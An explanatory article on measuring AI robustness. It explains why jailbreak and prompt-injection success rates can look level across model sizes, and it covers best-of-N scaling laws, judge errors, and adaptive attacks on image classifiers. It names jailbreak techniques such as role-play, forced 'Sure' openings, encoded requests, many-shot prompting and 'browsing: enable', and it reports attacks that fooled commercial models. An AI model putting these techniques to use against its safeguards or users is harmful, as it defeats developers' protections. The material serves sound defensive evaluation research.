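# Why AI defenses can look equally strong at every model size until the attacker changes

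## What does it mean to say that a defense holds at every model size?

When researchers say that a defense holds at every model size, they usually mean that attacks failed about equally often on each size they tested. A large language model is a program that produces text, and its size is usually given as its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Developers often release a model in several sizes, such as 3 billion, 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and they train most of these models to refuse certain requests. Some users try to get around the refusals, and outsiders try to turn the models against their users. Defenses are designed to stop such attempts. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that one defense, named self-defence, "narrows the vulnerability gap across model sizes, improving robustness uniformly". The results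 behind such a claim depend on the models and the defense, but also on who attacked, by what means and for how long.

### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning system get it wrong. For example, an attacker might start with a photograph of a cat that an image classifier labels correctly, then change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A person still sees the same cat, but the classifier now outputs "toaster". *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this 8/255 limit to show how well defined the early research problems were, because the goal was a wrong label, the limit was a number, and anyone could count the errors.

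A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a homework tutor never to give final answers. A pupil asks it to write a scene in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the answers appear in the dialogue. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this kind of role-play as a standard technique in its taxonomy of attacks. Others include telling the model to begin its reply with "Sure", or writing the request in a code that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover.

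With prompt injection the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. The attacker places instructions in material that the model will read while it works for someone else. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, built a harmless version at OpenAI: a model has to answer a factual question from a web page, and the page contains the right answer plus planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". Such attacks are possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as NIST points out. (NIST's name for this attack is *indirect* prompt injection, because its terminology also has a direct kind, which the user carries out. Below, prompt injection always means the third-party kind.)

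### What defenders do

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, classifies defenses by the stage at which they act. The easiest defense is to add instructions to the prompt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) mention an early example, the words "browsing: disable". A later variant, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still acts on it.

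Developers can also change the model itself. In safety training they reward it for declining harmful requests. In adversarial training they attack the model during training and teach it the correct response to the attacked inputs. Ordinary training looks for a model f that makes the average error L(f(x), y) small, where x is an input and y the right answer. Adversarial training looks for a model that makes the average of the *worst* error small:

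minimize over f: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here T is a set of changes that an attacker might make to the input without changing the right answer. T is the weak point because, as Zaremba and colleagues observe, developers cannot know in advance every change an attacker might try, so in practice they train against attacks they have already seen.

A filter is a separate program, often another language model, that reads the user's input or the model's output and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. The model itself is unchanged. NIST cautions that attackers can fool filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

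All of these defenses can make a model less useful. A model that refuses every request would pass any jailbreak test, so a low attack success rate means little until someone has checked that the model is still useful.

### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate. Testers list n goals, each a forbidden behavior. For each goal, the attacker gets up to K responses from the model, and a judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model, decides whether any of those responses counts as success. The attack success rate is the number of goals met divided by n. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, stress that this is a fraction of goals, not of individual responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) instead divides the number of violating responses by the number of responses evaluated, and pairs the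 result with a baseline of how often the model gives violating answers when nobody attacks it.

The two ways of counting can lie far apart. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, a single try succeeds 1% of the time, while at least one of 90 tries succeeds about 60% of the time. The model and the quality of each try are the same in both cases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing two such rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

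The judge's mistakes also affect the measured success rate. If the true rate is α, the measured rate will on average be α times the share of real successes the judge recognizes, plus (1 − α) times the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. A comparison of small and large models therefore needs a judge that errs in the same way on both, which equal overall accuracy does not guarantee.

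### What fixes a threat regime

Security researchers describe the attacker with a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either trivially false or impossible to refute. The claim is trivially false if the attacker may do anything, including overwriting the model's parameters, and impossible to refute if the defender can dismiss each successful attack afterwards as the wrong sort.

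The term *threat regime* will stand for the set of attackers that a test allows. Five things fix it:

- Goal: the behavior that counts as success. Making a model print "HACKED!" is a different goal from making it send out the user's files.
- Access: what the attacker can see and touch.
- Method: a fixed template, a mathematical search for a string of characters that works, a second language model that rewords the request after each refusal, or a person typing.
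- Skill: how well the attacker uses the method. An experienced person gets more out of the same chat window than a beginner does, and a strong attacking model may get more than a weak one.
- Budget: the limit on effort, which testers may count in tries, in computation, in the size of the change to the input or, where the attacker plants text in the training data, in poisoned documents.

An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its weights (the parameters that connect its parts) and its gradients, which show how small changes in the input would change the output. The attacker can therefore search for a good attack by calculation. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish black-box attackers who see the probabilities the model assigns to possible words from those who see only the finished text. White-box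 access to a model doesn't necessarily include knowledge of a separate filter, so careful testers also state what the attacker knows about the defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defense works except short secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as encryption keys. Security engineers call this rule Kerckhoffs' principle.

An attacker's budget is harder to state for language models than for images. For images, the main constraint was the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. With language models, as Rando and colleagues note, researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, so the size of the change is no longer a limit. A tester who wants to bound the attacker has to limit tries, computation or working time instead.

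The attacker's method can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is prepared in advance and does not change in response to the defense. An example is a published list of jailbreak prompts that worked on older models. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the particular defense. Attackers made a very small adaptation to "browsing: disable" when they learned to write "browsing: enable". A person with a chat window can adapt an attack without white-box access or much computation. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of very limited value as evidence, because existing attacks and their settings were tuned to existing defenses. Yet *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, use a fixed attack strategy. Nasr and colleagues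 broke twelve published language-model defenses with adaptive attacks.

### What "scale" can mean

"Larger" is also ambiguous. It can mean more parameters or more training computation, which grows with both the parameter count and the amount of training text. It can also mean more computation at use, since a reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and the operator can let the same trained model reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues distinguish training scale from reasoning at use, and they measure how the attacker's success varies jointly with the attacker's resources and the model's reasoning. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) distinguishes model size, the defender's computation for adversarial training, and the attacker's computation. A result for one of these measures may not hold for another.

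### One slice of a surface

Let R(S, B, A) be the success rate of attacker A, with budget B, against a model of size S. S is the number of parameters unless the text names another kind of scale. A covers the attacker's goal, access, method and skill. The defense, the list of goals and the judge stay fixed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same form. It defines risk as a function of the model, the attack policy and the number of queries allowed, and estimates it as the share of trials in which the attack succeeds within that many queries.

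For a given attacker, R forms a surface over model size and budget. A chart of success against size fixes the budget at some value B₀ and the attacker at some A₀, so it shows one slice of one surface. A level line on that chart means that R(S, B₀, A₀) is about the same for every S tested. Most readers will take "the defense holds at every size" as the much broader claim that R stays low as S grows, for any attacker with any budget.

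Testing a defense against one attacker at every model size doesn't determine how well other attackers would do, but it does limit the possibilities. An attacker who gains extra tries can always leave them unused, so the best achievable success rate never falls as the budget rises. Likewise, the strongest attacker in a threat regime does at least as well as any attacker in the test. Apart from sampling and judging errors, a measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what is possible in that regime. NIST similarly warns that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find, and that each evaluation describes a particular moment.

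A level line invites two opposite mistakes.

A defense that holds at every model size in a test may not be secure for long. Attack success can be near zero at every size because the attacker was weak, and it may rise, for all models or only for some, once the attacker gets more tries or a better method. Carlini and colleagues illustrate how much a test can miss by comparing a system that never fails with one that fails at random once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of telling the two apart, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for the failure.

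A level line also doesn't show that size, or the defense, made no difference. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models that receive a request for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both, though breaking the second model took ten times as many attempts. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its *work factor*, and it can rise steeply with model size even when a chart drawn at one budget is flat.

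Researchers differ over how much a higher work factor is worth. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computation because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that real attackers have limited means, and that a defender achieves something by making attacks cost more than they are worth. Nasr and colleagues agree that a defense can rest on the computation needed to break it, as cryptography does, but they don't count one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. The two sides still disagree about how much computation an attack should require, and a success rate at a single budget doesn't show how much is needed to break a given defense.

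## How can success rates stay level across sizes when the models differ?

Suppose a developer tests a small and a large model with the same attack. Whatever the prompt, each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the small model and a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the large one, so the large model is ten times as hard to break. But if the developer tries each of 100 prompts once on each model, there is about a 90% chance that the attack never succeeds on either model. A chart of success rate against model size would then show a level line at zero.

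More tries pull the two apart. With N independent tries per prompt, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives these chances of at least one success:

| Tries per prompt | Small model (1 in 1,000) | Large model (1 in 10,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The gap between the two models' attack success rates peaks at about 70 percentage points, near 2,600 tries. By 100,000 tries the rates are level again, now near 100% rather than near zero. The work factor stays tenfold throughout. For an even chance of success, the attacker needs about 690 tries against the small model and about 6,900 against the large one.

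### Scores near 0% and 100%

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, recorded a real case of two models that both had attack success rates near zero at first. Their attack alters a request at random, for example by scrambling letters or changing capitals, and repeats until one version works or N versions have failed. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. When they asked once, in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one request (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. After up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, the rates were 78% and 50%. Both models date from 2024, and the rise comes partly from the altered wording as well as the extra tries. Still, nobody could have predicted the 28-point gap from the two initial scores.

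Success rates near 100% can also hide differences between models. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 tries per request. One of their attackers, Jailbreak-R1, is a model that other researchers had trained to reword requests. It succeeded on 99.97% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini and 98.66% against Llama, so the two would look equally weak on a chart. With ADV-LLM, a model that generates text to append to the request, the rates were 75% against GPT-4.1-mini and 100% against Llama. Only the attacker differed between the two comparisons, which used the same targets, judge and number of tries.

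*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that an attack's success rate rises smoothly with the attacker's computation, so testers can often avoid rates near 0% or 100% by adjusting the attack.

### Too few cases, or too few tries

A score of zero also leaves a good deal of room for the true rate. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

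p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So if 100 trials produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule and warns that observing no events doesn't show that a treatment is free of the effect. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that other confidence levels can be used. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/n.

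If attacks on a small, a medium and a large model each succeed 0 times in 100 trials, the true success rates could still be 2%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The upper limit for such a result is about 3% per try, which would give an attacker with 100 tries a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if all prompts are equally hard. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

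Sampling error can also hide differences in the middle of the scale. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate will usually fall between 40% and 60%, so two models with true rates of 45% and 55% can easily have about the same measured rate.

More prompts reduce this kind of error, but they don't make up for too few tries at each prompt. With a million prompts and one try at each, the developer in the opening example would measure rates close to 0.1% and 0.01%. Those would be precise estimates for an attacker who gives up after one try, but the developer could use them to predict what 10,000 tries can do only if every prompt were equally hard.

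*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a best-of-N score is meaningful only if the N tries differ from one another, which requires some randomness in the attack, the model or the defense. Hughes and colleagues sent unaltered requests 500 times with the models' sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, and success barely rose. A chart of such a test would show a level line across budgets because the attacker had made nearly the same try 500 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking for this by counting the distinct responses to each prompt and dividing by N. In its own main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

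### Why a few hard prompts flatten the curve

Real prompts aren't equally hard. Suppose that 90 of a test's 100 prompts work once in 100 tries on average, and the other 10 once in 100,000. The average success rate on a single try is 0.9%. After 1,000 tries on each prompt, the attacker has broken nearly all of the easier prompts and hardly any of the harder ones, so the rate is 90%. After 10,000 tries it is 91%, and after 100,000 it is 96% and still rising. Someone who looked only at the results between 1,000 and 10,000 tries might wrongly conclude that the defense had held for the 10 harder prompts.

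A second model, on which every prompt has the same 0.9% chance, would score the same as this one on the first try. After 1,000 tries, the attacker would have broken 99.99% of prompts on the uniform model and 90% on the mixed one. For a given average chance per try, repeated tries always break the most prompts when all prompts are equally hard, because further tries on an easy prompt that is already broken gain nothing. The ranking of two models can even reverse as N grows. Feng and colleagues found such a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM on the first try, overtook it by the 15th, and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000.

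As a rough rule, after N tries the attacker has probably broken the prompts whose chance of breaking per try is well above 1/N, but not those whose chance is well below it. The share of prompts still unbroken is therefore close to the share whose chance is under 1/N. At large N, the curve depends almost entirely on how many prompts have chances near zero, and a small test reveals very little about those.

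On any one prompt, the chance that all N tries fail shrinks exponentially, because each further try multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. Averaged over many prompts, it can shrink much more slowly, as a power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average follows a power law N^(−b) at large N when the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. In Hughes and colleagues' records, each prompt followed its own exponential, and the average followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B. The attack had broken that model on every prompt within the budget, leaving no tail of very hard prompts, and its average success rose faster than any power law.

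### The dispute over the curve

Researchers disagree about how many very hard prompts there are, and so about how success grows with tries. Hughes and colleagues started from the observed curves. Writing ASR for the attack success rate, they fitted

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and kind of input. Once most prompts have fallen, the left side nearly equals the share still unbroken. Each tenfold increase in tries then multiplies that share by 10^(−b), which is about one half if b is 0.3. They found that b was similar for many models while a varied a good deal. Under this law, two models with the same b differ by a constant work factor, (a₂/a₁)^(1/b). With b at 0.3, a model whose a is twice as large takes about ten times as many tries, so a modest gap on the chart can stand for a large difference in effort.

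Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to forecast the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were too low for the models that the attack broke most often. Their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 also flattened at large numbers of tries, which they traced to their grading. The program stopped trying once an automatic judge reported a success. When people later rejected some of those successes, the requests counted as failures even though the attacker had tries left.

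Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to fitting a straight line through the logarithms of such data. The points all come from the same tries, so their errors aren't independent, and some points are much noisier than others. The unbroken share may also be the sum of a large term that fades quickly and a small term that fades slowly. In that case, a small test measures the large term, which won't matter later. They recommend fitting the distribution of difficulty across prompts and using most of the tries on the hardest prompts.

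Feng and colleagues take this approach. They assume that the chances per try follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large N this gives

ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. A tester who has already measured success after n tries can use a simpler version:

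ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n/N)^α

If 40% of prompts have fallen after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast is 76% after 1,000 and 90% after 10,000. A larger α means faster growth. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows fast when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.)

They tested the Beta method on three attackers, two models and two judges, with HarmBench's 159 requests. From 100 tries per request, it forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by 12 points because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 tries will never succeed. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method forecast 77% and the Beta method 89%, while the measured rate was 93%. This is good evidence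 for extrapolating tenfold, but the experiment didn't test whether the same exponent holds over a hundredfold increase.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that under a strong attack the power law gives way to something faster. In their formula the unbroken share after N tries is about

C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

With μ = 0 this is a power law. With a positive μ, even the hardest prompt has at least a 1 − e^(−μ) chance of working on each try. Halder and colleagues tested Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with and without extra text that automated methods had produced to defeat the refusals. (They call this prompt injection, but the text is part of the user's own request, so by the definitions used here it is a jailbreak.) Without the extra text, success followed a power law. With it, success against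 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from the power law, while success against a stronger model that they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it. If that contrast holds more widely, success rates against a weak and a strong model could be similar over the first few tries and then diverge very quickly.

### A drifting exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the crossover. Biroli defines a prompt's barrier as −log(p), so that a higher barrier means a harder prompt, and finds that barriers follow a bell curve across prompts. If m is the average barrier and s its spread, the unbroken share after N tries is approximately

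average over ξ of exp(−N e^(−m + sξ))

where ξ is a standard bell-curve variable. This distribution has fewer extremely hard prompts than any power law would require, so the exponent rises slowly as N grows.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with HarmBench's own judge, the exponent rose from 0.24 at 100 tries to 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. For prompts still unbroken after 100 tries, forecasting with the exponent fixed at 0.24 gives about a 44% survival rate at 3,000 tries, while the measured exponents imply roughly 22%.

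For two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Biroli fitted the law to 100 altered versions of each of 400 AdvBench prompts, then used it to predict a separate run with 10,000 versions of each. The law's predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta model. But the fit used 300 answers to every version, or 30,000 per prompt, which is more than the 10,000 in the run it predicted. Feng and colleagues needed only 100 answers per prompt for their shorter extrapolation.

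Biroli explains the exponential crossover by the limited number of prompts. Any finite test set has a hardest prompt. Once the attacker has broken all the others, the average follows that prompt's curve, and the curve for any single prompt falls exponentially. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 prompts, the crossover came later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. This doesn't settle the matter for Halder and colleagues, because Biroli altered the prompts with random noise, while the attack that produced their crossover searched step by step for text that works. Biroli says the model doesn't describe attacks of that kind. Rerunning their attack on a much larger set of prompts could settle it. If the crossover stayed at the same N, the attack would have given every prompt a minimum chance of success.

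Automatic judges' errors also add up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly reports success on 0.3% of harmless answers. After 1,000 tries, it will report at least one success on 95% of prompts, even for a model that nobody can break, so every size will score near the top. Biroli had two judges grade the same 12 million answers from the 3-billion-parameter model. One flagged 4.4% as successes and the other 0.3%. In a blind hand check of answers to the same prompts from the longer run, only 14% of the first judge's flags were real successes, compared with 79% of the second's.

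The choice of judge even changed how level the two Qwen models looked. After 10,000 tries, the stricter judge left 5 of 400 prompts unbroken on the smaller model and 25 on the larger. When Biroli counted only successes on which both judges agreed, the numbers were 39 and 43. (They don't show which size is safer, because Biroli tuned the strength of the noise separately for each model.)

### Extrapolating from a small test

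The four accounts give different answers to someone who has tested N tries and wants to know about ten times as many.

| Account | Effect of ten times as many tries on the unbroken share, at large N |
| --- | --- |
| Hughes and colleagues | Multiplies it by 10^(−b), the same factor each time |
| Feng and colleagues | Multiplies it by 10^(−α), the same factor each time |
| Halder and colleagues, strong attack | Multiplies it by 10^(−ν) and also by e^(−9μN), which soon becomes tiny |
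| Biroli | Multiplies it by a factor that gets smaller as N grows |

Under either of the last two, a tester who fits a fixed exponent at small N will underestimate the attacker, and the error grows the further they extrapolate. For a tenfold extrapolation, the Beta method has the better record with limited data. For a hundredfold extrapolation, Biroli's rising exponent fits better, but the evidence comes from two open models of modest size and only English prompts. In both cases the constants are specific to one combination of model, attacker, judge and prompt set, so a tester who compares sizes has to refit them for each size.

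None of these laws can extrapolate from a test that recorded no successes at any size. A fit to only failures gives a success chance of zero, so the tester has only the 3/n limit. To extrapolate, the tester needs to make enough tries that at least some prompts succeed on each model.

All four laws also assume that the attacker keeps using the same method. Kazdan and colleagues say their own method requires each try to be an independent draw with a fixed chance of success, which excludes attackers who learn from earlier refusals. Even using a different kind of random alteration changes the constants. On one Qwen model and the same 100 prompts, Biroli's fits imply a typical chance of success per try of about 1.4% for scrambled text and 4.9% for noise added to the model's internal representation of the words. A better method can matter more than extra tries. Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000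 tries to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random alterations alone, but 274 when they added many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

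## What did image classifiers and Go programs show about fixed attacks?

Image classifiers provide the longest record of what a better attack method can do, because researchers have attacked them under numerical budgets for more than a decade. Most of the experiments described here use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 test images. The usual score is accuracy under attack, which is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has altered them. Higher accuracy means a lower attack success rate.

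### Searching inside epsilon

Researchers call the limit on the size of the change epsilon (ε). For CIFAR-10, it is usually 8/255, or about 0.031, per pixel value. Other limits apply to the overall size of the change or the number of altered pixels.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each of them. Nobody can try all the combinations, so a white-box attacker uses the gradient to decide where to look. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out as follows:

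1. Start from a random altered image within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's error, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the error.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in the direction that increases the error.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often hundreds of times.

In symbols, each round computes

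x_new = clip(x + α · sign(gradient of L at x))

where L is the error and "clip" is step 4. The search works only if the gradient points somewhere useful. A defense can therefore defeat it in two ways. It can remove the harmful images from the region that ε allows, or it can leave them there and spoil the gradient. The accuracy measured with one gradient attack may be the same in both cases.

### Defenses that hid their gradients

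Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors claimed they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits the inventors had set on the attacker.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, and a slightly larger one flips a digit, so the attacker has no slope to follow. The inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against a gradient attack adapted to such codes. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding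 when running the classifier but used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to break.

In the inventors' own tests, images prepared against a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. An attacker who can see the model should do at least as well as one who can't, so the white-box attack was evidently missing harmful images that existed. Athalye and colleagues list other signs that an attack is failing in this way. Random guessing may find harmful images that the gradient search misses, or an attack with no limit on ε may still fail on some images.

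According to Tramèr and colleagues, by 2020 researchers were testing nearly all of their new defenses against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr's team then picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the defenses' inventors had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own.

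Their attack on a defense called k-winners-take-all shows how much such changes can matter. In each layer of the network, the defense keeps only the largest outputs (a tenth of them in the version they attacked) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the classifier's error jumps from one flat stretch to another. The gradient is correct on each stretch, but it applies only to a tiny region and can't be used to predict the error beyond the next jump. The defense's inventors ran gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 13.1% accuracy for the plain version and 50.0% with adversarial training.

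Tramèr and colleagues first ran an attack for 400 steps. The error fluctuated wildly, and harmful images seemed to turn up by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. After 100 steps of this new attack, accuracy was 0% for the plain version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Another of the thirteen defenses used random numbers to classify each image, and it had a 5% to 10% chance of mislabeling a typical unaltered test image. An attacker could beat it by submitting the same image until the classifier made a mistake.

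No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. That limitation remains in 2026. Scionis, Melis and colleagues built new automated combinations of attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), but these all follow gradients, and they caution that the results may not be reliable for defenses that hide gradients. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defenses in 2025, so the problem isn't confined to images.

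### Adversarial training held within its budget

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 did not hide their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either. The better known, the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports 44% for the same work on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Measured accuracy was only about three points lower under this later standard test, whereas thermometer encoding had lost 50 points to a single new attack.

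The likely reason is that the attack runs inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the developer runs projected gradient descent against the current model, typically for ten steps. The attack changes whenever the model does, so the model can't just learn to resist a fixed set of altered images. This works only if the attack is strong. The thermometer encoding defense also used adversarial training, but with an attack that the encoding had weakened, and the classifier then failed against a better one.

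In 2026 Scionis and colleagues tested adversarial training further by tuning combinations of attacks on 17 defenses and trying them on 13 others, with up to 12,000 passes through the model per image. At the standard limits on how much each pixel could change, the new attacks and AutoAttack differed by only 0.2 points on average, with AutoAttack slightly stronger. One of the best CIFAR-10 models kept 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 67.9% under the new attacks.

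The protection was much weaker against changes that the training had not covered. A classifier for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, had been trained against attacks that could change each pixel only by a limited amount, and it kept about 54% accuracy under both sets of attacks. When Scionis and colleagues limited the overall size of the change instead, it kept 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under their own attacks. These accuracies were measured against known attacks and are not mathematical proofs like those certified defenses provide.

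### How far more computation can go

Adversarial training works within its budget, but it leaves many images unprotected. Debenedetti and colleagues asked whether more computation would close the gap. They adversarially trained 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers with roughly 36 to 266 million parameters, took the best result at each level of training computation C, and fitted

accuracy under AutoAttack (%) = 50.86 × C^0.01

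With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise 60% to roughly 61.4%. The fit covers only a hundredfold range of computation, so it is a weak guide far beyond that range. It may also be too pessimistic. When Debenedetti and colleagues followed a published recipe reported to reach 63.58% accuracy, they got 59.92% and could not find out why. They also found that accuracy rose considerably faster with computation when they added artificially generated training images.

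Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated model size from the amount of training data. They fitted

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the error (a mixture of errors on attacked and unaltered images), N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants, and B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Even with perfect generated images, the formula puts the ceiling for accuracy under attack at about 90%.

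The researchers' best model reached 73.71% accuracy on attacked images at ε = 8/255, beating the previous record by about three points. It labeled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The researchers estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what their best model needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

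Part of the remaining error comes from invalid test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong, and the team judged 727 of them invalid. In some, the attack had erased the original object, and in others it had produced a convincing picture of something else. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the model got right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the formula. This agreement is suggestive, but the human estimate rests on only three team members. Without the invalid images, the model still trails people, with 79.49% accuracy compared with about 96%.

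Bartoldson and colleagues also showed that parameter count is a poor measure of scale. The previous record-holder had 267 million parameters. With the same training computation, they trained a 79-million-parameter model on more images, and it scored about one point higher. On a chart of accuracy against parameter count alone, larger models could have looked slightly less robust.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* treats these two projects as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution for images. The more recent *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies vision-language models, which take both images and text. It finds that extra computation when these models run can make them considerably more robust, provided their training has prepared them to apply security instructions to attacked inputs. Most of the models it tested were small.

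Commercial models remain easy to fool with altered images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary projected gradient descent on public CLIP models, which match images with text, then showed the altered images to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and other commercial systems. They tried to make the systems mistake one person for another or accept sexual images that a filter should catch. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. They did not compare model sizes, so the experiment gives no scaling trend. Still, a technique from 2016 worked without access to the weights of these systems, all of which are far larger than any CIFAR-10 classifier.

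### One epsilon at a time

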